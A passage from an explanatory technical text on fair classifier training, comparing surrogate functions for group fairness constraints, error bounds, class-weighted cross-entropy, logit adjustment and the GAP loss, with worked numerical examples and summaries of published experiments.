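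| Function | φ(s) | s = −10 | s = 0.5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step (the count) | 1 if s > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | s | −10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Hinge | max(s + 1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^s) | 0.00 | 0.97 | 10.00 |
| Sigmoid | σ(s) | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Steep sigmoid, k = 10 | σ(ks) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed step, μ = 0.01 | see below | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

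The smoothed step starts from a ramp that is 0 up to s = −0.5, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 from s = 0.5. Each of the ramp's two corners comes from an expression of the form max(u, 0), which Khatti and colleagues replace with ½(u + √(u² + μ)) to round the corner. A smaller μ gives a sharper corner, and multiplying s by a constant makes the curve steeper, as k does for the sigmoid.

The first three surrogates are convex, which means that their graphs never bend downwards. A convex loss is easy to minimise because gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one. However, an increasing convex function has no upper limit, so cases far above the threshold get very large values. The sigmoid and the smoothed step stay between 0 and 1 (only approximately for the smoothed step) and follow the count much better, but they cannot be convex.

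Convexity is worth less here than it sounds. A fairness penalty subtracts one group's average from another's, and the difference of two convex functions is generally not convex. Only the linear function survives the subtraction, and even then only if s itself is linear in the weights. For a neural network like BERT it isn't, so the case for unbounded surrogates is weak there. (Cross-entropy can also stand in for a group's accuracy, as it does in the GAP loss.)

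### The linear surrogate and the covariance proxy

The linear surrogate is the oldest of these in wide use, under another name. In 2017, Zafar and colleagues proposed limiting the covariance between group membership and s. This covariance proxy is the same thing as the linear surrogate up to a constant. With membership coded as 0 or 1,

covariance = (n_A × n_B / n²) × (average s in A − average s in B)

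where n is the total number of cases, up to a sign that depends on which group has code 1.

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that a classifier's true fairness can change while its relaxed fairness stays the same. Raising the threshold by 1 lowers s by 1 for everyone, so the difference between the two group averages doesn't change, but the true difference in positive predictions may change a great deal. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a linear classifier that satisfies the relaxed constraint and a shifted copy of it have the same relaxed fairness but different true fairness.

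The eight-point example has the same problem with accuracy. With φ(m) = m, the average margin at t = 2.7 is 1.0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The linear difference of 0.5 happens to match the true accuracy difference, but it is the same at every other threshold, including t = 3.5, where both groups have an accuracy of 3/4. The two groups have equal base rates, and raising t adds as much to the margins of the negatives as it takes from those of the positives, so neither average changes. If the base rates were unequal, the threshold would have some effect on the linear difference.

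Zafar and colleagues also proposed a version for error rates, in which correctly classified cases contribute 0 and misclassified ones contribute minus their distance from the threshold. Yao and colleagues prove that, for overall accuracy, setting its covariance to zero equalises the total distance by which the classifier misses, divided by group size. The number of misses can still differ. On the eight points, this measure does no better than the linear one. It differs between the groups by 0.25 at every threshold, although the true accuracy difference is zero everywhere except between t = 2 and t = 3.

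Another attempt, by Wu and colleagues in 2019, limited two functions, one that always lies above the true difference and one that always lies below it. Meeting both limits also limits the true difference. On the illustrative data of Lohaus and colleagues, however, no classifier could meet both limits until they were set above 1.13. A difference between two rates can never exceed 1, so limits that loose allow any true difference.

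### How sharp should the sigmoid be?

Soft accuracy does give the eight points a slope. At threshold t, most terms cancel between the two groups, leaving

soft difference = ½ × [σ(k(t − 2)) + σ(k(3 − t)) − 1]

At t = 2.7 the true difference is 0.5. The table shows the soft difference for several values of k, how far it falls short of 0.5, and its slope with respect to t. The last column gives the slope for the spread-out version of the example, in which each group has infinitely many cases.

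| Sharpness k | Soft difference | Shortfall from 0.5 | Slope, eight cases | Slope, unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.02 | −0.22 | −0.38 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.00 | about −5 × 10⁻¹² | −0.50 |
| Step function | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

With k = 1, the slope has the right sign (a larger t shrinks the difference), but the surrogate gives only a quarter of the true difference. With k = 100, it gives the full difference but has almost no slope, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 would need about two billion steps to move t from 2.7 to 3. On these eight cases, the slope is steepest near k = 6, and raising k further makes the surrogate more accurate but flattens its slope.

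This drawback disappears with unlimited cases. A steep sigmoid takes its slope almost entirely from cases within about 3/k of the threshold, which is 0.03 at k = 100. The eight-point example has no case that close to 2.7, but an unlimited population has plenty, and its slope at k = 100 is the true slope of −0.5. The right sharpness therefore depends on how many cases each training step uses. With 16 cases per group from the spread-out example, an average of 2.4 per group lie within 3/k of the threshold at k = 10, and about 0.25 at k = 100. A developer can make the same count on real data, where the smallest group is the most important to check.

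The developer also does not fully control the sharpness. Halving all of a classifier's distances from the threshold leaves its decisions unchanged, but its sigmoid then behaves as if k were half as large. In the table, going from k = 10 to k = 1 cuts the soft difference from 0.48 to 0.12 without changing any predictions. Training can therefore lower a penalty on the soft difference by moving scores closer to the threshold. The cross-entropy term in the loss counteracts this, because it is high for correct predictions made with low confidence. Whether it does so enough depends on the penalty weight, so developers need to check the true difference during training as well as the soft one.

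### Surrogate error

The shortfall column shows an example of surrogate error, the difference between the surrogate's value and the true measure. Yao and colleagues call it the surrogate-fairness gap. It equals the average of (step − φ) in one group minus the same average in the other. Training lowers the surrogate's value but has no direct effect on the surrogate error, so a classifier can reach a surrogate value of zero while the true difference is still large.

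With an unbounded surrogate, a few cases can cause most of this error. Suppose every case in two groups of 100 is truly positive. In group A, 99 cases lie 0.1 below the threshold and one lies 9.9 above it. In group B, 50 lie 0.1 below and 50 lie 0.1 above. The true accuracies are 1% and 50%. But the average of s is 0 in both groups, because the one extreme case in group A cancels the other 99, so the linear surrogate shows no gap between the groups.

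Capping the function limits the influence of the extreme case but isn't enough to fix the example. A sigmoid with k = 1 gives soft accuracies of 48% and 50%, because it assigns nearly the same value to correct and incorrect predictions that are 0.1 from the threshold. With k = 50, the soft accuracies are 1.7% and 50%. A surrogate therefore needs to be both bounded and steep near the threshold.

Extreme cases are common in real data. Yao and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on three standard datasets and plotted the signed distances. These outliers made up 7.6% of cases in Adult (census records, predicting an income above $50,000), 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in Bank Marketing (predicting whether a client will take out a term deposit). Almost all had positive distances, so they did not cancel each other out.

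Linear fairness constraints are less reliable with flexible classifiers. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 Adult cases under such a constraint. When they let the model be complex, tightening the constraint had no effect on the true difference. They attribute this to the model's ability to satisfy the constraint by moving a few selected cases far from the boundary, with almost no loss of accuracy. Fairness then depended more on the complexity setting than on the setting meant to control fairness.

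### What a small soft difference guarantees

A bounded surrogate comes with a guarantee, and it applies to accuracy as well as to positive predictions. Suppose that every soft value lies within g of the right end. Each correct prediction has a value between 1 − g and 1, and each wrong one has a value between 0 and g, with g below one half. Then in any group

(1 − g) × accuracy ≤ soft accuracy ≤ (1 − g) × accuracy + g

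The left side is the lowest possible total, with every correct prediction at 1 − g and every wrong one at 0. The right side is the highest, with correct ones at 1 and wrong ones at g. Apply the left inequality to the more accurate group and the right inequality to the other, then subtract. If the soft difference is at most e,

true accuracy difference ≤ (e + g) / (1 − g)

At t = 2.7 with k = 10, the closest of the eight points is 0.3 from the threshold, so g is 0.047. The soft difference is 0.476, and the bound is 0.55, compared with a true difference of 0.5. With k = 1 the bound is 0.95, which is almost uninformative.

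The published versions of this result are slightly wrong. Khatti and colleagues give the bound as e + g, which fails in a small example. Suppose a third of the soft values in one group are 0.75 and the rest are practically 0, while all of them in the other group are 0.25. Both averages are 0.25, so e = 0, and every value is within 0.25 of 0 or 1, so g = 0.25. The published bound therefore allows a true difference of at most 25 points, but the actual difference is 33 points, since a third of the first group is above one half and nobody in the second group is. The corrected formula gives 0.25/0.75, which equals the true difference of one third, so it cannot be improved in general.

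The mistake is in the proof, which rescales the surrogate from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. This doubles the values' distance from the ends of the range to as much as 2g, so the corrected proof gives a bound of e + 2g. This bound is valid but looser than (e + g)/(1 − g) whenever either bound is below 1.

Yao and colleagues give the bound as e/2 + g, which fails on the same example. Their proof assumes a function that passes through the origin, but a sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero. The errors hardly matter when g is small (at e = 0 and g = 0.01 the correct value is 0.0101), but a developer who relies on the bound while using a sigmoid with a gentle slope will be too optimistic.

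In practice, some cases always lie near the threshold, and a single one can push g close to one half and make the bound useless. These cases can be set aside. If a share of each group falls outside the g-limits, the bound grows by at most half the sum of the two shares, which is 10 percentage points when the share is 10% in each group. The second theorem of Yao and colleagues has a similar term. The guarantee covers only the cases used to calculate it, not new ones.

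### Comparisons on real data

Yao and colleagues compared the surrogates as penalties for violating demographic parity. They trained linear classifiers on 70% of each dataset, used 5% for validation and tested on the remaining 25%. The groups were men and women in Adult, two age bands in Bank Marketing, and black and white defendants in COMPAS. The table shows the remaining difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions on the test set, in percentage points, with standard deviations.

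| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 19.2 ± 0.3 | 28.1 ± 3.5 |
| Linear | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 3.7 ± 4.1 | 3.9 ± 2.2 |
| Hinge | 5.1 ± 2.5 | 3.5 ± 3.7 | 3.3 ± 2.1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 5.2 ± 2.5 | 4.3 ± 3.8 | 3.9 ± 2.1 |
| Sigmoid | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 4.4 | 3.4 ± 1.3 |
| Steep sigmoid | 2.9 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 1.8 |

Most of the reduction in the accuracy gap between groups came from adding a penalty, whichever surrogate was used. Accuracy fell by about three points on Adult, two on Bank Marketing and three to four on COMPAS, with little difference between surrogates. The steep sigmoid had the lowest average gap on every dataset, but its lead over the linear surrogate clearly exceeded the spread between runs only on Adult.

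It also had an advantage in tuning, because the other surrogates had no sharpness setting. The researchers chose its sharpness from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on the validation set. The validation sets were small, with about 260 defendants in COMPAS and about 100 clients from the smaller age group in Bank Marketing.

They also tried to shrink the surrogate error by multiplying one group's surrogate by a factor and updating that factor between rounds of training until the surrogate matched the count. On Adult, this helped the unbounded functions (the difference with the linear function fell from 6.0 to 5.3 points) but hurt the bounded ones (with the steep sigmoid, it rose from 2.9 to 3.7). This is roughly what one would expect if the correction helps only when the error is large.

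Khatti and colleagues tested something closer to the guarantee. They used a constraint instead of a penalty to require that the lower group's rate of positive predictions be at least a chosen fraction of the higher group's. They computed both rates with the surrogate, then checked which fraction the hard predictions achieved. They used a small neural network on Adult and a linear model on Law School, a dataset of 20,798 law students with race as the sensitive attribute.

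With no extra scaling, the smoothed step nearly achieved the requested ratio, while the sigmoid fell well short. After the researchers multiplied s by 50, both matched it closely. These results are for training data, but the paper reports similar results on test data.

Even with a scaling of 50, the slope probably did not vanish as it did in the eight-point example. In their main experiments, Khatti and colleagues computed each gradient from the whole training set, 26,048 cases for Adult, so the window around the threshold was probably never empty. Training took longer with the smoothed step, averaging 380 minutes per run on Adult on a laptop processor, against 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance proxy.

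Their results also show how little a constraint on positive predictions does for accuracy parity. With the ratio held at 0.8, the Adult classifier was right for 76.4% of men and 91.5% of women. On Law School the two groups' accuracies were 92.4% and 77.9%. (The paper's table labels these columns male and female too, but the overall figure fits only the sizes of the racial groups.)

With a second fairness constraint on the Adult dataset, accuracy fell to 69.3% for men and 88.8% for women. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone would score 69.1% and 88.8%. The surrogate tracked the constraint closely, and the constraint led the classifier to predict a low income for almost everyone.

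Lohaus and colleagues encountered the same problem when they compared methods on six datasets, with ten repetitions each and a required fairness difference of zero. On Adult, every method that achieved demographic parity was close to the constant classifier. The linear relaxations did reasonably well with linear models on some datasets and usually got worse with nonlinear ones.

Their own method, SearchFair, reliably brought the difference between groups close to zero, and only a non-convex method from Cotter and colleagues did as well. SearchFair uses a loose convex surrogate as the penalty but doesn't use the surrogate's value to judge fairness. It repeatedly halves an interval of penalty weights, keeping the half in which the difference between groups, computed by counting predictions, changes sign.

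### When minimising a surrogate gives the right classifier

The theory in Song and colleagues helps to explain SearchFair's success with a loose surrogate, which looks odd if the surrogate error is what matters. Assuming unlimited data and a classifier that can take any shape, they ask whether minimising the surrogate objective leads to the same decisions as minimising the count-based objective, for a given penalty weight λ. This property is a version of Fisher consistency, the standard requirement that a surrogate lead to the best possible decisions in the limit.

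Their objective is an accuracy loss plus λ times a signed fairness term, without an absolute value, so it favours one particular group. For convex losses and demographic parity, their theorem reduces the question to slopes at s = 0, where a decision is on the edge:

- The accuracy loss must have a lower slope for positive cases than for negative ones.
- The gap between those two slopes must equal the gap between the fairness term's slopes for the two groups.
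- For a case exactly on the ideal boundary, the pulls from the accuracy loss and from the fairness term must cancel.

Cross-entropy has slopes of −½ and ½ at zero, a gap of −1. The covariance proxy, suitably scaled, also has a gap of −1, and the pulls cancel. So cross-entropy paired with the linear surrogate passes the test, even though the pair performed badly above.

The two findings are compatible. The linear surrogate can still push each case in the right direction, even though a value of zero is little evidence about the true difference. With the right λ the decisions are right, but the surrogate cannot reveal which λ closes the difference. Finding it requires counting correct predictions, as SearchFair does. The second condition then matters less, because a mismatched gap has the same effect as a different λ. The bounded functions have a guarantee about their value, but the theorem's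 convexity assumption excludes them.

The penalty weight also has an upper limit. Consider a kind of applicant with a 20% chance of being truly positive and a 90% chance of belonging to the group whose scores the penalty lowers, when that group makes up half the population. With cross-entropy and the linear penalty, the best score for this applicant satisfies

σ(s) = 0.2 − λ × (0.9 − 0.5)

At λ = 0.3 the right side is 0.08, a valid probability. At λ = 0.5 it is 0, and at λ = 0.6 it is −0.04, which no score can produce. At this last value, each unit decrease in s lowers the penalty term by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and raises cross-entropy by at most 0.2. The total loss therefore decreases without bound as s goes to minus infinity, so training has no solution.

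The limit for a whole dataset is the smallest of the limits for each kind of case, so a few near-certain negatives from the penalised group can bring it close to zero. The problem comes from combining a linear function with a signed penalty. Neither a sigmoid penalty nor a squared difference can decrease without bound, because the sigmoid is bounded and the squared difference is never negative.

In a simulation where the limit on λ was 1.18, the true objective came closest to its best value when the settings met the conditions, and the gap grew steeply once λ passed the limit. The researchers built their classifier from the true probabilities, which real developers do not have.

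They also predicted serious delinquency for 150,000 borrowers, comparing true positive rates for people under 25 and everyone else. With a linear penalty on a support vector machine (a classifier trained with the hinge loss), the difference fell from 12.7 points to 0.15 at λ = 0.9, and their cost-weighted error did not increase. At λ = 2 the difference was 49 points. With logistic regression, it crossed zero near λ = 0.4.

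Those near-zero figures make the result look better than it is. Only about 220 of the borrowers were both under 25 and delinquent, so the true positive rate for that group has a standard error of around three percentage points. The best λ was also chosen on the same predictions used to compute the reported figures. The steep rise after the minimum is more useful in practice, since it shows that increasing the penalty weight past that point can make a classifier much less fair.

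The theorems cover demographic parity and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates), but not accuracy parity, whose fairness term depends on correct predictions in both classes. For accuracy parity, the bound of (e + g)/(1 − g) holds for a bounded surrogate, but this work does not guarantee that minimising the surrogate produces the best classifier that satisfies accuracy parity.

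## Weighting the cross-entropy by class

A popular surrogate for balanced accuracy multiplies each case's cross-entropy loss by a weight for its class. The weights don't depend on group, but they still matter for accuracy parity because a group's accuracy depends on its mix of classes.

Plain cross-entropy gives a rare class little weight because it averages over cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive and a classifier cannot tell positives from negatives. Its loss is lowest, at 0.33, when it gives every case a 0.1 probability of being positive. With a threshold of 0.5, it then labels every case negative, which gives 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Better features don't remove the problem. At the optimum, the classifier gives each case its true probability q of being positive, so it flags only cases with q above 0.5. This rule maximizes plain accuracy, but a rare class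 may have few such cases.

### The weighted loss and its optimum

Class-weighted cross-entropy is

−(1 / n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × log(probability given to the true class of case i)

The usual weights are the inverse class frequencies. In the example, each positive case has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each negative case a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11, so both classes have the same total weight. Only the ratio of the weights, here 9, affects which classifier is best.

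For cases with true probability q, a classifier that outputs p has an expected loss of

−w₁ q log p − w₀ (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where w₁ is the weight on positives and w₀ the weight on negatives. The slope with respect to p is zero at

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive the same formula for any number of classes. For a case with q = 0.3, the weighted classifier outputs 3 / (3 + 0.78) = 0.79 and labels the case positive, while the unweighted one outputs 0.3 and labels it negative. The weighted output exceeds 0.5 exactly when w₁q > w₀(1 − q). With inverse-frequency weights, this means that q exceeds the positive class's frequency, here 0.1.

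The outputs are no longer true probabilities, since only 30% of the cases that score 0.79 are positive. The weights add the same constant, log(w₁/w₀) = 2.2, to every case's log-odds, so anyone who needs a probability has to subtract that constant and convert the result back. In principle, a developer can therefore get the same decisions by training without weights and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1.

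### The best average can leave the classes unequal

Inverse-frequency weighting is meant to maximize balanced accuracy. Suppose a classifier starts flagging an additional share m of all cases, each with probability q of being positive, and let π be the frequency of the positive class. The true positive rate rises by mq/π and the false positive rate by m(1 − q)/(1 − π). Balanced accuracy improves when the first increase is larger, which happens when q > π. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, call it a classic result that the weighted loss is Fisher consistent for balanced accuracy.

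The classifier with the highest average accuracy across classes may not be equally accurate on each class. In this invented example, the 1,000 cases are of three kinds that the classifier can tell apart.

| Kind | Cases | Positives | q | Weighted output | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | negative |
| 2 | 400 | 48 | 0.12 | 0.55 | positive |
| 3 | 100 | 47 | 0.47 | 0.89 | positive |

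The weighted classifier gets 95 of the 100 positives right (95%) and 495 of the 900 negatives (55%). Its balanced accuracy is 75%, the highest any rule can reach. Flagging only kind 3 gets 47% of positives and 94% of negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. To make the two accuracies equal, a developer could flag kind 3 and a random 54% of kind 2. Both accuracies would then be 73%, two percentage points below the best balanced accuracy.

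If a classifier is 95% accurate on positives and 55% accurate on negatives, its overall accuracy is 75% in a group with a 50% base rate and 59% in a group with a 10% base rate.

In their 2026 preprint, Gupta and colleagues calculate the weights separately within each group and write that the group's error then "equivalently maps to Balanced Accuracy". The weighted loss targets balanced accuracy, but lowering it does not guarantee higher balanced accuracy. If the classifier can tell the groups apart, its effective threshold in each group is that group's base rate. With the base rates in the tweet data, it would flag a tweet in Standard American English above a 75% chance of a toxic label, and one in African American English only above 96%. It would therefore flag a tweet with a 90% chance only if the tweet were in Standard American English. That may be a reasonable correction if the annotators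 were biased, but a developer should choose it deliberately.

### Class Balanced Accuracy

Kovatchev and colleagues arrived at class weights by another route in their 2022 preprint. Their Class Balanced Accuracy (CBA) scales each class's loss by the other class's count. Despite the name it is a loss, so lower is better. If the rarer class has a cases, the commoner class has b, and N = a + b, then

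CBA = (b / N) × (total cross-entropy of the rarer class) + (a / N) × (total cross-entropy of the commoner class)

A class's total is its count times its average, so this equals

CBA = (ab / N) × (average loss of the rarer class + average loss of the commoner class)

The weights have the ratio b/a, as inverse-frequency weights do, so both weightings give the same best classifier. According to the preprint, CBA becomes twice the ordinary cross-entropy when the classes are the same size, but this is true only for a dataset of four cases. With a = b = N/2, the factor ab/N is N/4 and the sum of the two averages is twice the ordinary cross-entropy, so CBA is N/2 times the ordinary cross-entropy, or 500 times for 1,000 cases.

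When CBA is used on its own, the constant factor ab/N only rescales the gradient steps. But the preprint penalizes the difference in CBA between groups, so the factor makes the penalty depend on group size. If a group of 1,000 and a group of 100 have the same mix of classes and the same average losses, the larger group's CBA is ten times the smaller's. Replacing ab/N with one half removes this dependence.

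### Why the weights fade in large networks

Class weights set the trade-off between errors on one class and errors on the other. This trade-off may not arise for a large neural network, because the network can fit every training case.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights can lose most of their effect over long training. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. They used 5,000 training images per class and class weights with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, for most ratios, its predictions were indistinguishable from those of an unweighted network. On average, 82%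 of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine starting points, which smooths out some random variation, but the weights still seem to have mattered no more than the starting point.

The same thing happened when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, so that the true classes overlapped but the network could still fit the sample. They also removed some of the cats or dogs and weighted the loss to compensate. The removal shifted the predictions, and the weights did not rebalance them.

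A one-dimensional example explains the fading. Suppose the negative training case nearest the boundary is at x = 0 and the nearest positive one is at x = 1. The classifier's log-odds score is a × (x − t), where t is the boundary and a is the steepness. Once both cases are well on the right side, each one's loss is close to its weight times e^(−margin). The margin is a(1 − t) for the positive case and at for the negative one, and the total loss is lowest at

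t = 1/2 − log(w₁/w₀) / (2a)

With a weight ratio of 9, the best boundary is at 0.39 when a = 10, at 0.49 when a = 100 and at 0.499 when a = 1,000. Without weights, it is at 0.5 for every a. Since both cases are already on the right side of the boundary, increasing the steepness a always lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising a, and the boundary drifts to the midpoint whatever the weights. The weights shift the margins by a fixed amount, which matters less as the margins grow.

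*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for linear classifiers on linearly separable data. As the classifier's parameters grow, its boundary approaches the one with the largest margin on both sides, with or without class weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account for deep networks, based on the same tendency of gradient descent toward large margins.

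The example also suggests why some common training techniques preserve the effect of the class weights. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the size of a network's parameters, keeps a from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the parameters, and they found that it didn't restore the effect. With L2 regularisation, the strength of the class weighting therefore depends on a setting that the developer chose for other reasons.

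Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, and the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually train BERT on a new task for only three or four epochs, so class weights probably still have an effect in a toxicity classifier built this way, although how much depends on when training stops.

### Shifting and scaling the scores

Other methods change the logits instead of the weights. Logits are the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Menon and colleagues propose two forms of logit adjustment, both using the logarithm of each class's frequency.

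- After ordinary training, subtract τ × log(class frequency) from each class's score, then choose the label with the highest score.
- During training, add τ × log(class frequency) to each class's score inside the loss, then leave it out when predicting. A rare class then has to reach a higher score to get the same loss.

With two classes and τ = 1, adjusting after training is the threshold shift described above, from 0.5 to the class's frequency. Other values of τ are useful because large networks often give badly calibrated probabilities. The developer has to choose τ on held-out data.

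The researchers tested both on image datasets with rare classes. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class was 100 times as frequent as its rarest, the balanced error (1 minus balanced accuracy) was 27.2% with plain cross-entropy, 22.6% with the adjustment after training and 22.3% with the adjusted loss. The best τ for the adjustment after training lowered the error to 19.1%, but that figure assumes a developer could have found the best value. Common classes still generally had lower error rates than rare ones under every method, as expected when the target is an average.

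Kini and colleagues prove that the effect of an additive shift inside the loss fades with training, as the effect of class weights does, but the effect of multiplying the margins does not. In the one-dimensional example, if the loss halves the positive case's margin, the boundary approaches the point where a(1 − t)/2 = at, which is t = 1/3, as a grows. The positive case ends up twice as far from the boundary as the negative one, and more training does not undo this.

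Multiplication has a drawback at the start of training, when all scores are near zero. A factor of one half on the positive margin then has the same effect on the gradient as a class weight of one half, so it slows learning of the class it should help. Kini and colleagues therefore combine the factor with an additive shift, in what they call the vector-scaling loss. The table shows their accuracies on CIFAR-10 with equally sized classes in the test set, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. Class sizes decline step by step in the "gradual" version, and the "half rare" version has five common classes and five rare ones. In both, the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest.

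| Loss | Gradual | Half rare |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Additive shift | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Multiplicative scaling | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Both (vector scaling) | 80.8% | 79.1% |

Class weights help much less than changes to the scores. The table doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding to them, though one might expect this from the theorem. The theorem describes the end of very long training, and real training stops earlier. The researchers also tuned the last three methods on the same images they used to report accuracy, which favours those methods over plain cross-entropy and the fixed weights.

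The effect of scaling also depends on how it enters the loss. In *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, Mor and Carmon (2025) compare scaling each case's margins by a factor for its true class with scaling each class's score by that class's own factor. Scaling the scores has no effect on the final boundary with two classes, and with three or more it can perform arbitrarily badly for any choice of factors and may not even fit the training data. They confirm that the additive shift inside the loss ends at the same boundary as plain cross-entropy, and that the shift after training helps. In their model, the shift after training does better than margin scaling when all classes are equally easy to recognise or the more common ones are easier, and margin scaling may do better otherwise.

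Kini and colleagues also let the factors depend on both class and group. They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, using the two backgrounds as the groups. Only 1.2% of the training images show a waterbird over land. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 68.1% with plain cross-entropy, 70.1% with an additive shift, and 76.7% with vector scaling. The average difference in error rate between the two backgrounds fell from 25.3 points to 18.1 with vector scaling, and to about 12 when they also updated the weights during training from measured losses. These are large improvements, but the error rates are still far from equal.

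### What class weights still do

Recent studies mostly confirm that the effect of the weights fades during training, and they clarify what the weights contribute before then. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small student-style replication on CIFAR-10, found the same fading. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the effect, and dropout preserved none. In the same study, a linear classifier trained on data it could not separate kept responding to the importance weights until the end of training.

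*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines the early phase of training in a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10. With plain cross-entropy, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 and the common from the rare by step 150, but did not separate the two rare digits until step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it improved on all four together by about step 70.

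In their simplified mathematical model, which uses squared error in place of cross-entropy, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a measure of how much of the data carries it. When common classes are R times as large as rare ones, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, or about 3.2 times as long for R = 10. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their frequency cuts this ratio to 1.13 for R = 10, and to at most 1.41 for any R. Training ends at the same classifier with or without the weights. The model covers only learning on the training data, so it explains why weights speed up learning of rare classes but not how long to train.

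Between a small classifier with plenty of data and a network that fits everything lies a common practice: keeping a trained network fixed and retraining only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that class weights keep working there, but that inverse-frequency weights are too weak to equalise the errors on the two classes. Let r be the ratio of common to rare cases, π the rare class's frequency, and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of retraining cases. For squared error and two bell-shaped clouds of data with the same spread, the ratio of weights that gives equal errors is

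r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

With 1,000 cases, 200 inputs and a rare class of 20%, r is 4 but the required ratio is 7. In this symmetric setting the best average and equal errors would coincide with unlimited data, so the gap comes entirely from the shortage of data. A weight can equalise the errors only if δ is below 2π, which means the layer must have fewer inputs than twice the number of rare cases. BERT's smaller version passes 768 numbers to its last layer, so by this formula a developer would need more than 384 rare cases. That figure is rough because real features overlap, which reduces their effective number. Discarding common cases until the classes match also equalises the errors in this setting, but both errors are higher than with the right weights.

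Autor and colleagues question whether to use weights in training at all. They compared weighted training with unweighted training followed by the formula for p. The tasks were diagnosing chest X-rays and classifying CIFAR images, with one class weighted 99:1 in most settings and inverse-frequency weights in one. They scored both methods by the weighted loss, which should favour weighted training. Correcting afterwards gave a lower average loss in all seven settings, by 7% for pneumonia, 3.7% with inverse-frequency weights and 27% for pictures of cats. Its advantage in actual decisions was smaller, and it had none in two settings.

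The researchers attribute this to how little a heavily weighted loss rewards better estimates. With two classes weighted 99:1, the best output is 0.92 when q is 0.1 and 0.99 when q is 0.5. A classifier that cannot distinguish a 10% chance of pneumonia from a 50% chance therefore incurs little extra loss, and the gradient that would teach it the difference is weak. Milder weights should do less damage, which fits the smaller drop in performance with inverse-frequency weights. Fading does not explain the drop, since the best results came within the first ten epochs.

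Zhao and Thrampoulidis's speed-up does not contradict this, because they did not compare weighted training with a correction after training. For a large network, the better default is to train without class weights and then move the threshold. This also keeps the outputs usable as probabilities, and the developer can move the threshold again without retraining if the class frequencies change after deployment.

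## Penalising the difference between group losses

Class weights change which errors a classifier makes, but they don't compare groups. The most direct way to add that comparison is to compute each group's loss and penalise the difference. Gupta and colleagues call their version the Group Accuracy Parity (GAP) loss and present it as the first differentiable loss for accuracy parity.

### Computing the GAP loss

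With two groups, each training step on a batch of cases goes as follows:

1. Split the batch by group.
2. Average the cross-entropy within each group, with or without class weights. Call the results L₁ and L₀.
3. Add L₁ and L₀ to get the overall loss.
4. Square L₁ − L₀, multiply it by the penalty weight λ, and add it to the overall loss.
5. Take a gradient step on the total.

The total is

GAP = L₁ + L₀ + λ(L₁ − L₀)²

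With group losses of 0.9 and 0.3 and λ = 1, it is 1.2 + 0.36 = 1.56.

The formula differs slightly between papers. In the 2025 paper, GAP refers only to the squared difference, and the overall loss is a separate term. In a 2024 preprint on target-group detection, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues combine both in one formula and add the group losses without weighting them by size, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

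The class weights in step 2 determine whether the penalty targets plain or balanced accuracy. The 2024 preprint uses them, so it compares the groups on balanced accuracy. The 2025 paper also uses them but reports differences in plain accuracy, which is a different target when base rates differ, as they do between the two dialects.

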